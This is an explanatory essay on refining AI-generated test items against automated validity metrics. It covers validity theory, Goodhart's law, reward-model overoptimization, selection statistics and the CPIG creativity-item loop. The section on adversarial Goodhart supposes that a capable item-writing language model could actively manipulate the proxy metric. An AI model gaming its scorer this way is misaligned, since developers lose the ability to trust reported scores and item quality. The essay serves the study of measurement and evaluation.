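# Refining generated test items against automated validity metrics, and how the metric can stop measuring what the test is for

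## What a test measures and how a generate-score-revise loop works

A generate-score-revise loop is a method of writing test questions by computer. A language model drafts the questions, a program scores each draft, and the developer keeps the drafts that score well and drops the rest or sends them back for rewriting. The cycle can run many times in an afternoon without anyone taking the test. Developers have built these loops for creativity problems, personality questionnaires, school tests and the benchmarks that rank language models.

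The score is usually an automated validity metric, a number that a program computes without human test-takers and that the developer treats as evidence of a question's quality. One generator of creativity problems, for example, refines its items using what its makers call "automated validity metrics." Psychologists worked out a demanding definition of validity in the 1950s, and a metric can rise for many rounds of revision without the test coming any closer to meeting it.

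### Items and their statistics

In a reading test for twelve-year-olds, each pupil might read ten short passages and answer four multiple-choice questions about each. Each question, with its options and answer key, is an item. The construct is the attribute the developer wants to measure, in this case reading comprehension. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) defines a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". Nobody can observe comprehension directly, so the developer has to infer it from the pupils' answers and could infer wrongly.

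Once a few hundred pupils have taken the test, developers can calculate several statistics from their answers. An item's difficulty is the share of pupils who get it right so, confusingly, a higher figure means an easier item. Its discrimination is how well it separates strong readers from weak ones, often calculated as the correlation between success on the item and the score on all the other items. An item that everyone answers correctly cannot discriminate. If weaker pupils do better on an item than stronger ones, the answer key probably contains a mistake.

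A test is reliable as a whole if the same pupil would get much the same score on another day, with other passages, or from a different marker. One easy way to estimate reliability from a single sitting is to measure internal consistency, which is how strongly the items correlate with one another. Developers usually summarise internal consistency in a figure called Cronbach's alpha.

None of these figures depends on whether the test measures reading. If the passages cover volcanoes and the Roman army, a well-informed pupil may be able to answer most of the questions without reading the passages. The items may still have sensible difficulties, discriminate well and correlate with one another, but the test would be a reliable measure of general knowledge rather than reading. Cronbach and Meehl warned that high internal consistency may even lower validity. It supports validity only where the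 theory of the trait calls for highly correlated items. A developer who drops every item that correlates weakly with the rest could easily lose the few questions on irony and keep thirty on vocabulary, and alpha would rise as a result.

### What validity belongs to

Validity belongs to the inferences people draw from test scores, though people often call the test itself valid. Cronbach and Meehl thought this usage naive: "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." Forty years later, Samuel Messick's *Validity of Psychological Assessment* likewise placed validity in what the scores mean and what people do because of that meaning. For example, a reading score might justify the conclusion that a pupil can cope with the class textbook without supporting a conclusion about her teacher.

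Cronbach and Meehl illustrate how to defend such an interpretation with an imagined test, X, whose scores correlate .50 with how much students' palms sweat when an experimenter tells them they have failed a psychology exam. As a prediction of sweating, the correlation needs no further defence. The claim that X measures proneness to anxiety does, because X might equally measure academic ambition. The investigator therefore collects more evidence. In the example, X correlates .45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and .68 with an established anxiety scale. Average scores fall in the expected order across four groups, from patients in an anxiety state down to psychopathic personalities. X has almost no correlation with social class or vocational aims, which is evidence against the ambition interpretation. Confidence in the anxiety interpretation comes from the whole pattern, in which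 the near-zero correlations matter as much as the larger ones.

Besides computing correlations, an investigator can watch people take the test. If pupils fail a mathematics item because they misread the question, a low score reflects something other than weak mathematics. An investigator can also look at the effects of coaching. Cronbach and Meehl concluded that if coaching raises test scores without changing schoolwork, the test has poor validity as a measure of intellectual functioning in school.

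Messick sorted all this evidence into six aspects of what he regarded as one overall judgement. They apply to the reading test roughly as follows.

| Aspect | Question about the reading test |
|---|---|
| Content | Do the passages and questions cover the kinds of reading that matter, in fair proportion? |
| Substantive | Do pupils reach their answers by understanding the passage? |
| Structural | Does the way the marks add up match the way the parts of comprehension fit together? |
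| Generalisability | Do scores mean the same with other passages, on other days and for other groups of pupils? |
| External | Do scores go along with other measures of reading, and less with measures of something else? |
| Consequential | What happens to pupils because of their scores, and does any harm come from a flaw in the test? |

A program that has only the text of the items can supply evidence on content and, with strong assumptions, on structure. The evidence in the other rows depends on people answering the questions, or on what happens to them afterwards.

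The professional code for this work is *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which three American associations of education researchers (AERA), psychologists (APA) and measurement specialists (NCME) have published together since 1966. The current edition dates from 2014. As of June 2026, a revision was on track for public comment in early fall, according to NCME's *President's Message* (2026).

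### Two ways to fail

Messick named two major threats to construct validity and held that both affect every assessment. The first, construct underrepresentation, occurs when a test is too narrow, as when a reading test made up of fact-finding questions leaves out inference. The second, construct-irrelevant variance, occurs when people's scores differ for reasons unrelated to the construct.

The irrelevant part can raise or lower scores. If a science test is written in dense prose, pupils who know the science but read poorly get scores that are too low. Scores are too high when a passage is familiar to some readers, or when the format gives the answer away. For example, if the correct option is usually the longest, a pupil can do well by picking the longest.

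People can disagree about what is irrelevant to a test. Messick's example is skill in communicating mathematical ideas, which contaminates a test of mathematical knowledge but belongs in a test of the broader "mathematical power" that American mathematics teachers had put into their standards. A developer who picks an automated metric takes a side in such disagreements, perhaps without noticing.

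### From templates to language models

Good test items are expensive. *A review of automatic item generation techniques leveraging large language models* (Tan, Armoush and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate of up to $2,000 for a single item in a high-stakes examination. Researchers in educational measurement responded with automatic item generation, which at first relied on templates. Experts map out the knowledge that a problem requires and write a model item with gaps in it, and a computer fills the gaps with permitted values, such as a patient's age or a test result. Developers of medical licensing examinations adopted this method. Computer scientists were meanwhile working on automatic question generation, but the two groups barely read each other's papers. Language models gave them a common tool. Tan and colleagues found 60 studies in a search that ended in August 2023, two of them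 from 2019 and 33 from 2022 alone. The most common models were Google's T5 and BERT, both now very old. Researchers used models to prepare source texts, write items, and then filter or rank them, but many of the studies did not report the items' measurement properties. Language models had made items cheap to write, but checking them still required experts and test-takers. Automated metrics are an attempt to make checking cheaper too.

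### The loop step by step

Systems differ in their details, but the general procedure has five steps.

1. Specify. The developer writes down the construct, the format and the limits: inference questions on 200-word passages for twelve-year-olds, say, with four options and one correct answer.
2. Generate. A language model writes a batch of candidates from the specification, often with a few sample items in the prompt.
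3. Score. A program computes the metric, either for each item or for a set of items taken together.
4. Select or revise. The developer, or a program acting on the developer's rule, uses the scores to decide what happens to each candidate and what goes into the next prompt.
5. Stop. The loop ends when the scores pass a threshold, when they no longer rise, or after a fixed number of rounds.

Optimisation pressure is how hard the procedure pushes towards high scores. It is mild if the procedure keeps one candidate in three, and strong if it keeps one in a thousand or rewrites each item fifty times.

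The effect of the loop depends on how the developer uses the score in step 4. The simplest use is to filter finished items. This leaves the items unchanged, so the result can never score higher than the best candidate already in the pool. Alternatively, the developer can put the top-scoring items into the next prompt as examples. The model will then tend to copy whatever those items have in common, including features that nobody wanted. The score can also come with written comments, for instance that two of the options are both defensible, and the model then rewrites the item to address them. Comments can repair a fault where filtering would only discard the item, but they also show the model the scorer's criteria, so it can tailor the item to them.

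The metrics themselves fall into four main kinds:

- Rule checks. A program counts the options, compares their lengths, applies a readability formula or looks for repeated wording. These checks are cheap and repeatable, and take no account of meaning.
- Embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, so that texts with similar meaning lie close together. The developer can use the distances to find items that duplicate one another or stray from their group.
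- Simulated respondents. Language models answer the items in place of people, sometimes in the role of pupils of differing ability, and the developer calculates difficulty or discrimination from their answers.
- Judge models. A language model reads each item and rates it against criteria such as clarity or fit to the specification.

Some developers of these metrics make only limited claims for them. NCME's *Generative Psychometrics for Automatic Item Development and In-Silico Structural Validity*, which announces a November 2026 talk by Hudson Golino of the University of Virginia, describes a workflow that uses embeddings to examine how generated items group together. It presents the result as a screening stage and preliminary evidence, and leaves structural validity to be established with data from human respondents.

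A stand-in measure, or proxy, can eventually replace the criterion it was first checked against. Cronbach and Meehl gave the example of the thermometer. People first accepted the expansion of mercury as a sign of temperature because it matched how hot things felt. It then proved steadier than touch and made the melting points of materials more regular, and physicists eventually developed a theory that explained its behaviour. By then, touch was no longer the criterion. An automated metric could in principle replace its criterion too, but it would first have to agree with many independent observations, and a loop that uses only its own metric produces none.

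After a successful run, a developer might claim that the metric rose, that the items improved, or that the test measures reading comprehension. The loop's own records are enough to support the first claim. The second requires a judgement from outside the loop, such as expert ratings or a trial with pupils, and the third requires the wider evidence that Messick described. A held-out check is evidence that was not used to generate, select or revise the items. Cronbach and Meehl asked for something similar in 1955, when they argued that even a new way of scoring an existing test requires validation on a fresh body of data.

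### Goodhart's law

A metric that tracked quality before the loop often cannot be relied on to track it afterwards, which increases the need for outside evidence. The British economist Charles Goodhart wrote in a 1975 paper on monetary policy that a statistical regularity is liable to break down once someone puts pressure on it to control something. The more familiar version, that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target, is a later paraphrase. In a generate-score-revise loop, the regularity is the link between an item's score and its quality, and revising items to raise their scores puts pressure on that link. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguished four ways such a link fails and noted that they often occur together.

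Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. Anyone who selects on an imperfect measure selects partly for the thing they want and partly for the measure's errors. A developer who keeps the ten reading items that a judge model rates highest out of a thousand will get some excellent items and some that the judge overrated. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this as unavoidable with any inexact metric. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of rational agents, compares it to drafting basketball players on height alone, and treats it as the easiest variant to address because Bayesian statistics can correct for it. The correction lets the developer predict how much worse the items will be than their scores suggest, but it doesn't remove the noise from the metric. The selected items are still better, on average, than items picked at random, and simple arithmetic gives the size of the gain.

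Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection pushes items outside the range where anyone has seen the metric work. Among ordinary passages, rarer words may go with more discriminating questions, but a loop that selects for rare words will end up with passages that no twelve-year-old can read, and every pupil will guess. Sometimes the developer's model of the relationship was always approximate, and its errors start to matter at the extremes. In other cases the relationship itself changes there. Manheim and Garrabrant mention wind gauges that read too low in winds stronger than the instrument can withstand. Because the change can be sudden, *Embedded Agency* rates this variant as harder to anticipate than the regressional one. Typical outputs avoid the problem, which comes from optimising too hard.

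In causal Goodhart, the developer acts on something that accompanies quality but doesn't cause it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of language models optimised against a learned score, gives answer length as its example. Informative answers may be both longer and better, so the learned score rises with length, and optimisation then produces longer answers of the same quality. In test writing, careful authors may attach full explanations to their answer keys, and a model that learns to add explanations will raise a question's score without improving the question.

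Sources differ somewhat on where this causal variant begins. Manheim and Garrabrant say it requires an intervention that changes the system, whereas choosing among existing candidates on a mistaken causal theory only worsens the regressional or extremal problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* also counts selection on a misleading feature as causal, and expects it to look much like the regressional kind in experimental data. The narrower definition is more useful here because it separates the ways of using a score. Filtering is selection, while rewriting an item in response to comments is an intervention and can create causal failures that filtering alone would not. Feeding the best items back as examples is closer to evolution, which Manheim and Garrabrant mention as a form of selection in which each generation comes from the survivors of the last.

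Adversarial Goodhart involves another person with their own goals. The standard example, which may be untrue, is a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed cobras. If a publisher pays a contractor for each accepted item, the contractor has a similar incentive to learn which phrasings the judge model scores highly and to supply those. Manheim and Garrabrant connect this variant with Campbell's law, which holds that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more it attracts attempts to corrupt it.

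The other party could also be the language model that writes the items. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* defines the adversarial case as one in which the model actively manipulates the proxy. Its experiments gave no evidence of what that would look like, because the models were not capable enough to do this, and it cautions that the regularities it measured might break down with models that are. The models that write test items today are far more capable than the ones in that 2022 paper.

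## What happens when items are selected by a statistic

Much of what selection does to a set of test items follows from arithmetic, and a developer can work it out before generating any. Take 100 draft reading items and a metric that gives each one a score. In the simplest model, the score M is the item's real quality V plus an error E:

M = V + E

Quality here means whatever a proper trial with pupils would reveal about the item. Suppose that V and E are independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The metric then correlates .71 with quality, so it is useful but imperfect.

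### The best of a hundred

The scores have a variance of 2, so their standard deviation is about 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the top-scoring item has an expected score of about 3.55. Its expected quality is only about 1.77, because quality and error contribute equally to the variance of the scores and therefore, on average, to the top score.

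An item with a quality of 1.77 is still better than 96% of the drafts, so the developer has gained a lot by selecting it. But it would be a mistake to treat 3.55 as the item's quality. The same calculation for other numbers of candidates gives the following results.

| Candidates | Expected score of the winner | Expected quality of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
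| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 |

Each tenfold increase in candidates brings a smaller improvement, while the gap between score and quality keeps widening. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* gives the general rule that the winner's predicted quality is its lead over the average score multiplied by Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(E)), the share of the variation in scores that comes from quality. If the errors had a variance of 4, that share would be a fifth, and the best of 100 would score about 5.61 but have an expected quality of about 1.12. A developer who compared the two metrics by their winners' scores would therefore choose the worse one.

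Under this rule, expected quality always rises with the score. Stricter selection therefore exaggerates the gain but doesn't reverse it unless the score has a different kind of error.

Large errors may be more common than the bell curve implies. Suppose that one draft in a thousand contains a phrase that makes a judge model add ten points, whatever the item's quality. With 100 candidates, the phrase turns up in about one batch in ten, and the winner's expected quality is 1.61, slightly below the 1.77 in the table. With 1,000 candidates, it turns up in 63% of batches, and when it does, an item containing it nearly always wins. The expected winning score roughly doubles, from 4.2 to 8.3, while expected quality falls to 0.97. In this example, expected quality eventually rises again, because with enough candidates all the top-scoring items contain the phrase and the choice among them depends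 on quality. If the errors have heavy tails, so that larger and larger ones keep turning up as the pool grows, expected quality doesn't recover and instead falls towards the pool's average.

The other possibility is that the generator can increase the error while lowering quality. In the model above, each draft's error is fixed before the developer sees it, but rewriting can change it. Suppose each rewrite adds wording that the judge overvalues, raising E by 0.5, and clutters the question a little, lowering V by 0.1. After ten rounds, the item's score is 4 points higher and its quality is 1 point lower. This doesn't depend on a rare large error, and the score rises steadily, by 0.4 each round.

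### Where the curve turns down

The best-known measurement of such a reversal comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human labels would have cost too much, the OpenAI researchers used a "gold" model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained smaller proxy models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to imitate the gold model's preferences, then selected a language model's answers by the proxy's score and measured how the gold score changed.

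Their horizontal axis, d, is a measure of how far selection has moved the answers from what the model would ordinarily write. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For someone who draws n answers and keeps the best one, that divergence is the natural logarithm of n, minus (n − 1)/n. So d is 1.18 for the best of 10, 1.90 for the best of 100 and 2.43 for the best of 1,000. The average gold score, counted from zero at the start, followed the curve

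R = d(a − bd)

where a and b depend on the proxy. The curve rises at first, peaks at d = a/2b with a height of a²/4b, and returns to zero at d = a/b. The researchers settled on the formula after seeing data for up to 1,000 candidates, and then tested it on up to 60,000. It held.

The curve changes slowly as n increases, because d grows slowly with n. With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.2, the peak comes at d = 2.5, which takes about 1,400 candidates per answer kept. Losing the whole gain would take d = 5, or about 200 billion candidates. A developer who only filters finished items might pass the peak without noticing, but would run out of money long before the items became worse than unselected ones, at least if the errors behaved as they did in this experiment.

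Optimising in steps increases the distance much faster. The researchers also trained the answering model by reinforcement learning, in which each update starts from the model produced by the previous one, and the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Reinforcement learning also needed a greater distance to achieve the same improvement, so the two methods can't be compared on d alone, but their curves of gold score against proxy score looked similar. A loop that feeds its best items into the next prompt also optimises in steps.

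Several other findings may be useful to test developers. Larger proxies had a smaller b, so the gold score peaked later and higher. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A more capable answering model (6 billion parameters against 1.2 billion) started from better answers and gained less, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance. Under some simplifying assumptions, retraining the proxy on fresh labels k times during reinforcement learning raises the gold score by an amount proportional to d times the logarithm of k. Retraining helps with the failures of extremal Goodhart, which the researchers thought were mostly responsible for the downturn, but it doesn't reduce ordinary noise, which is reflected in a.

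The models came from the GPT-3 family and are long obsolete, so the values of a and b are of historical interest. The experiment also measured only how far the proxy drifted from the gold model, not from what people actually want, so the curve would not have shown an error that both models shared.

### Consistency and prediction

So far each item has had its own score, but many metrics apply to a set of items. The most common of these is internal consistency. Raising it can make a test better or much worse, depending on why it rises.

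Take k items, each scaled to have a variance of 1, with an average correlation of r between one item and another. Cronbach's alpha (in its standardised form) is

alpha = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Now suppose each item correlates c with some outcome that the test ought to predict, such as a teacher's rating of reading a year later. Psychologists call this outcome the criterion. The total score is the sum of the items, so its covariance with the criterion is kc. Its variance is k plus a contribution of r from each of the k(k − 1) ordered pairs of different items. Dividing the covariance by the square root of that variance gives the correlation between the total and the criterion:

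c√k / √(1 + (k − 1)r)

A larger r raises alpha but lowers the test's correlation with the criterion, because r appears only in the denominator of the formula for that correlation. With ten items and c = .3, raising r from .1 to .5 lifts alpha from .53 to .91 and lowers the correlation with the criterion from .69 to .40. If r is .5, adding more items would never bring the correlation above .42, because the new items would largely repeat the existing ones.

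The calculation assumes that c stays at .3 while r rises, which often isn't true. Items may correlate more strongly because they have become less noisy, for example because the developer removed ambiguous wording. Each item should then also predict the criterion better. The table below compares the two situations for ten items. The last column assumes that the items all measure a single attribute plus random noise, and that only the noise has changed.

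| r | Alpha | Correlation with criterion if c stays at .3 | Correlation with criterion if the items become less noisy |
|---|---|---|---|
| .1 | .53 | .69 | .69 |
| .3 | .81 | .49 | .85 |
| .5 | .91 | .40 | .90 |

The same rise in alpha accompanies a large loss in one column and a large gain in the other. A loop that uses only alpha cannot distinguish the two cases. This is especially worrying for generated items, because a language model can very easily make items agree by rewording one of them, whereas removing noise requires knowing what confuses pupils.

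Trafimow, Hyman and Kostyk (2023), in *Enhancing Predictive Power by Unamalgamating Multi-item Scales*, give an example in which two items correlate .5 with each other and .5 with the criterion. Raising one item's correlation with the criterion to .8 improves the total's prediction even if the correlation between the items rises to .9. They also qualify the usual advice that longer tests are better. If the first item correlates .5 with the criterion and every added item only .1, the total predicts less well with each addition. They suggest using each item as a separate predictor instead of adding the items up.

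They also argue that alpha is a poor guide to reliability in the older sense of getting the same result twice. They imagine a questionnaire that asks for the number of digits in your street address, the number of letters in your surname and your birth month. The answers would hardly correlate, so alpha would be close to zero, yet nearly everyone would give the same answers a month later.

Real data can show the same trade-off as the formulas. In a conference talk, *Alternative metaphors for validity*, Revelle and Garner (2024) reanalysed ten questions about household tasks from an earlier study of gender roles. Five concern jobs such as ironing, dusting and sewing on a button, and the other five concern repairs, changing fuses, shovelling snow and the like. Answers correlate fairly strongly within each group and hardly at all across the groups. They built short scales from one group or from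 both, and checked how well each scale predicted whether the respondent was a man or a woman.

| Scale | Alpha | Correlation with gender |
|---|---|---|
| Two items, ironing group | .72 | .52 |
| Five items, ironing group | .85 | .56 |
| Two items, repairs group | .79 | .54 |
| Five items, repairs group | .82 | .52 |
| Two items, mixed | .11 | .67 |
| Six items, mixed | .69 | .75 |
| Ten items, mixed | .77 | .74 |

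The two-item mixed scale predicts better than every scale drawn from a single group, but its alpha is so low that almost any screening procedure would reject it. A loop that selected items for their effect on alpha would have kept one group and discarded the other.

I would be wary of treating prediction as the solution, though, because a correlation with a criterion is another statistic that items can be selected on.

 

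Revelle and Garner also used a personality survey of more than 200,000 volunteers to pick the items that best predicted three outcomes. For attitudes to gun control, the best five items reached a correlation of .61, against .21 for scales of the "Big Five" personality traits and .50 for 27 narrower traits. For environmental behaviour, the best 10 items only equalled the 27 narrower traits, at .48. For interest in science, even the best 20 items reached only .31, against .36 for the 27 traits. The items selected for gun control were about voting for liberal or conservative candidates, so a developer who wanted to measure personality would have measured party politics instead, despite the high correlation. Revelle and Garner accept this because they want psychologists to spend less effort on constructs and more on predicting what people do.

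Noisy measurement may also harm prediction less than textbooks suggest. In *The Early Roots of Statistical Learning in the Psychometric Literature*, de Rooij, Pratiwi and colleagues (2019) simulated tests with reliability ranging from perfect down to .5. When the true correlation with the criterion was .20 or .25, as it often is in psychology, reliability made almost no difference to the accuracy of predictions for new people. It mattered more at .40, especially when they fitted the prediction on larger samples.

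### Ten copies of the best item

Developers can also go wrong by scoring items one at a time and averaging the scores. Suppose a judge model rates each item out of 10, and a test's score is the mean rating of its items. A mean can't exceed its largest value, so a ten-item test scores highest when it consists of ten copies of the best-rated item. If that item rates 9.4 and the next nine average 8.9, those ten items together score 8.95, while ten copies of the best one score 9.4.

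Copies of an item correlate perfectly with one another, so r = 1 and, by the formulas in the previous section, alpha is 1.00. But the total's correlation with the criterion falls to c, the correlation for a single item. With c = .3, the total of ten copies correlates .30 with the criterion, while the total of ten items that correlate .1 with one another would correlate .69. Copies also share the same error, so if the judge overrated the original item, its rating of the whole test is too high.

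Selecting the highest-rated items can fill a test with versions of the same question. A simple filter catches exact duplicates, but paraphrases are harder to catch. If a pool of 1,000 drafts contains 50 versions of one excellent question about a character's motive, the ten highest-rated items may all come from those 50, and each will look fine to a reviewer who reads it alone. Feeding the best items back into the prompt produces even more versions.

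The remedy is to score the set of items as a whole. A developer can fix in advance how many items each part of the construct gets, choose items one by one and credit each only for what it adds to those already chosen, or subtract a penalty for similarity from the mean rating. The penalty has to be large enough to outweigh the difference in ratings. It also depends on a measure of similarity, which can be wrong because two questions may share most of their words but test different skills.

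### The attenuation paradox

In the table of alphas above, making items less noisy had no downside. Psychometricians found in the 1940s that even this has a limit when items are marked right or wrong. The standard theory held that unreliability weakens, or attenuates, a test's correlation with anything else, so greater reliability should allow greater validity. Engelhard (1993), in *What is The Attenuation Paradox?*, traces the problem to Harold Gulliksen, who wrote in 1945 that reliability is highest when items correlate highly, are equally difficult, and are each answered correctly by about half of the test-takers. Gulliksen saw that these conditions fail if taken to the extreme, because half the group would then score zero and the other half would get full marks.

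Ledyard Tucker worked out the consequences a year later. If items of equal difficulty become perfectly reliable, anyone who passes one passes them all. The test then has only two possible scores, however many items it contains, and can't separate a good reader from an outstanding one. Jane Loevinger named the problem the attenuation paradox in 1954.

Raising a test's alpha can lower its correlation with the ability it is meant to measure. Suppose a reading test has ten items, each answered correctly by half of the pupils, and reading ability is normally distributed. If the items correlate .16 with one another, alpha is .66 and the total score correlates .81 with ability. If they correlate .44, alpha rises to .89 and the correlation with ability to .90. If they correlate perfectly, alpha reaches 1.00, but the correlation with ability falls to .80.

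This effect is separate from the loss through redundancy, where the items repeated one another while each item's correlation with the criterion stayed fixed. Here each item's correlation with ability doubles from .40 to .80 over the three cases, but the total score becomes a worse measure of ability because all ten items divide the pupils at the same point. A developer can avoid this by including easier and harder items, but that would not help a test whose items all cover the same narrow content.

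Lord (1954), in *Some Perspectives on "The Attenuation Paradox in Test Theory"*, replied that the paradox is real but that many people had a "greatly magnified notion" of how often it arises in actual achievement and aptitude tests. Lord considered the ordinary correlation coefficient, which measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line, inadequate here. With a coefficient that allows for curves, the paradox still occurred, but in a smaller range of cases. The ten-item example fits Lord's view, since the decline begins only when right-or-wrong items correlate at about .5 with one another, which is high for single questions. In a test of 100 such items, it would begin at around .25.

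Lord's more lasting point was that one coefficient for a whole group averages over people for whom the test works well and people for whom it works badly. It is better to ask how sharply the test discriminates for a particular decision about a particular person. Bunching items around the pass mark makes sense for a school that only wants to divide pupils into pass and fail, but not for one that wants to rank them. A loop that rewards both high discrimination and a 50% success rate follows Gulliksen's recipe whichever the school wants.

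The profession mostly carried on as before. Engelhard's *Reactions to the Attenuation Paradox* reports that Gulliksen left the problem out of his 1950 textbook. Tucker had been amazed at how low the best item reliabilities were in his results, but he still advised erring on the high side. This was probably sensible advice for the noisy items that people wrote by hand.

### Items chosen by chance

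In practice, the developer doesn't know the statistics exactly, as assumed above, but estimates them from a sample of people, so selection favours items that happen to do well in that sample. The American psychometrician Edward Cureton ridiculed the result in a 1950 paper, *Validity, Reliability, and Baloney*, which showed that items produced by pure chance can look valid if the same people are used to choose and check them. Gelman (2009), in *A longstanding principle in statistics*, published a note about Cureton's paper from the psychologist Hal Pashler, who had recently criticised some suspiciously high correlations in brain-imaging research. Pashler saw the same fault in that research, where voxels (the small cubes that make up a brain scan) were selected instead of test items.

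Coin tosses can reproduce the effect. If 30 pupils answer 100 items by tossing a coin for each, every item's true correlation with their real reading grades is zero. In a sample of 30, however, the observed correlations vary around zero with a standard deviation of about .19. The 20 highest will average about .26, and the total score on those 20 items will correlate about .77 with the grades of the same 30 pupils, although its expected correlation in a new class is zero.

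Larger samples shrink the spurious correlation but don't remove it. With 300 pupils the same procedure gives a correlation of about .34, and with 3,000 about .11. Developers can simulate thousands of respondents cheaply, so they can make this error small. They may then trust the result too much, because a larger sample doesn't correct for differences between simulated answers and those of real pupils.

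Cureton returned to the subject in 1951. According to de Rooij and colleagues, he wrote that the usual method of weighting predictors "over-fits", because "it fits the errors as well as the systematic trends in the data." The term is now standard in machine learning. Overfitting is worst with small samples, many predictors and weak effects, which often occur together in the early loops of a test-development project.

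### Cross-validation and its limit

The first remedy is to choose the items on one group of people and check them on another. Selmer Larson observed in 1931 that a prediction formula looks better on the data used to derive it than on any other, and that people nearly always want to use it on new data. *A Modern Theory of Cross-Validation through the Lens of Stability* (2025) counts Larson among the first to study sample splitting formally. But setting aside half the data only for checking is wasteful. At a 1950 Psychometric Society symposium, Charles Mosier proposed using each half for both purposes. The developer selects items on one half and checks them on the other, then swaps the halves. Modern versions follow the same logic but divide the data into five or ten parts, or leave out one person at a time.

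*Being accurate about accuracy in verbal deception detection* reports a reanalysis of data on SCAN, a technique for detecting lies in written statements that is popular with practitioners but heavily criticised by researchers. SCAN seemed able to tell lies from the truth when the classification rule was fitted and tested on the same statements. When each statement was predicted using a rule fitted only to the others, SCAN did no better than chance.

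Cross-validation works only if each split repeats every step that used the data. If a developer selects items on all the pupils and then splits the pupils to estimate the total's validity, items that correlated with the criterion by chance will still inflate the estimate. Reusing the same check group causes the same problem more gradually. Suppose a loop produces 50 worthless tests over 50 rounds, and the developer checks each one on the same 100 pupils. The best of the 50 will show a correlation of about .23 by luck. Choosing that test uses the check group for selection, so the group no longer provides a held-out check.

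Even a perfect split leaves a larger problem, which is bias. Part of an item's error is luck, which changes with each new sample of respondents or run of the judge model. The rest is bias, which belongs to the item and recurs every time, such as a judge model's tendency to score long questions higher. The best of 100 items in the earlier example had a score of 3.55 and a quality of 1.77. If its error is half luck and half bias, scoring it again on a fresh sample removes the luck and lowers its expected score to 2.66. The expected score stays there in every later sample, so the developer sees a stable, replicated figure that is still 50% higher than the item's quality.

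Researchers in other fields have met the same limit. *Mass spectrometry proteomic diagnosis*, a paper on diagnosing disease from proteins in the body, recommends an elaborate double form of cross-validation but still calls it "within-study" validation, because unknown influences may affect the entire dataset. Only a separate study can reveal them. A test developer's separate study also has to use something other than the metric.

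A set of questionnaire experiments shows that a stable statistic can be completely misleading. *A valid and reliable measure of nothing* recounts how an earlier researcher took a well-known scale of beliefs about whether people can change their intelligence and replaced "intelligence" with the nonsense word "gavagai". In the first of three studies, 400 people rated how far they agreed with statements such as "You can always substantially change how gavagai you are". The items had high internal consistency and a clear statistical structure, although nobody knew what they measured. Splitting the sample in half would very probably have given a high alpha in both halves.

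## Creativity problems refined for the originality of simulated answers

Creativity tests have no answer key, so a developer can't check a problem by counting how many people pick the right option. The developer normally has to give the problem to people and see whether the more creative ones write more creative answers. In *The creative psychometric item generator*, Laverghetta, Luchini and colleagues (2024) built a loop called CPIG that uses language models in place of the people.

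CPIG generates items for the creative problem-solving task. A person reads a short scenario about an everyday predicament and proposes a solution, which trained raters score for originality from 1 to 5. In one scenario, a coworker's roommate is making trouble at the office and could get both of them fired. The researchers assumed that better problems draw more original answers on average, so the mean originality of a problem's answers could serve as a proxy for its quality.

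### One round of the loop

Before the first round, GPT-3.5 Turbo produced 50 word lists, each with three names, a place and an action, such as Mark, Amy, Lucas, beach and swimming. The researchers checked the lists by hand and used the same ones in every run. A second model then wrote one scenario per list, with guidelines and some expert-written problems in its prompt. The lists made the writing task more concrete and kept the scenarios from all being about the same topics.

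A program then applies simple rules. It drops scenarios that are very hard to read (below 45 on Flesch's reading-ease scale), that have fewer than 140 words and punctuation marks combined, or that lack a set closing sentence. It also drops any scenario containing one of seven phrases, including "dilemma", "must decide" and "on the one hand". In early trials the models had sometimes listed possible solutions or reduced the problem to a choice between two, and these phrases were often a sign of such scenarios. The writing model gets ten attempts at each list. The researchers expected human experts to choose the final items, and intended the rules only to reduce how much the experts had to read.

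Language models then answer each remaining scenario 10 to 20 times. Because a model tends to give similar answers each time, many prompts include a profile of an imaginary person. Some profiles are demographic, such as a Hispanic woman who works in real estate. Others consist of statements from questionnaires on traits related to creativity, such as openness to experience or tolerance for ambiguity.

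RoBERTa, a small and now very old language model, scores each simulated answer for originality, and the item's score is the mean. An earlier project had fine-tuned the model on experts' ratings of people's answers. Four scenarios then go into the next round's prompt as examples, and the loop stops after five rounds.

The researchers compared three ways of choosing the four examples. Random selection served as a control. Greedy selection takes the four highest-scoring scenarios, but in early trials these grew more alike from round to round, as expected, since an average doesn't penalize repetition. The third method, called constraint satisfaction, searches every possible set of four (230,300 sets if all 50 lists yield a scenario). A set qualifies if its mean originality is at most slightly lower than that of the previous round's examples and its mean similarity is at most slightly higher.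 The method then picks the qualifying set with the highest originality. Because both limits are relative to the previous round, similarity could still rise a little each time.

Six models, all far less capable than today's, each wrote scenarios: three sizes of Llama 2, two of Vicuna 1.5, and Claude 3 Haiku. Each Llama and Vicuna model answered its own scenarios, and the smallest Llama also answered Claude's.

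### What rose over five rounds

Originality scores rose for every writing model and with both kinds of profile, and in some cases they more than doubled. When examples were selected at random, most scenarios scored low, so the gain came from choosing examples by their scores and not just from showing the model its own work. This is good evidence that the loop can raise its metric.

The evidence on variety is more mixed. Laverghetta and colleagues measured the similarity between scenarios as the cosine between their embeddings, which is 1 when two texts are practically identical. They reported that originality did not rise at the expense of variety, and that greedy and constrained selection both beat random selection in both respects. But they made this comparison after removing every scenario with a similarity above .95 to any other. With those scenarios included, greedy selection left far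 more pairs of near-duplicates than constrained selection, which eliminated most of them. A developer who wants varied problems should therefore prefer the constrained method, or at least remove duplicates after a greedy run.

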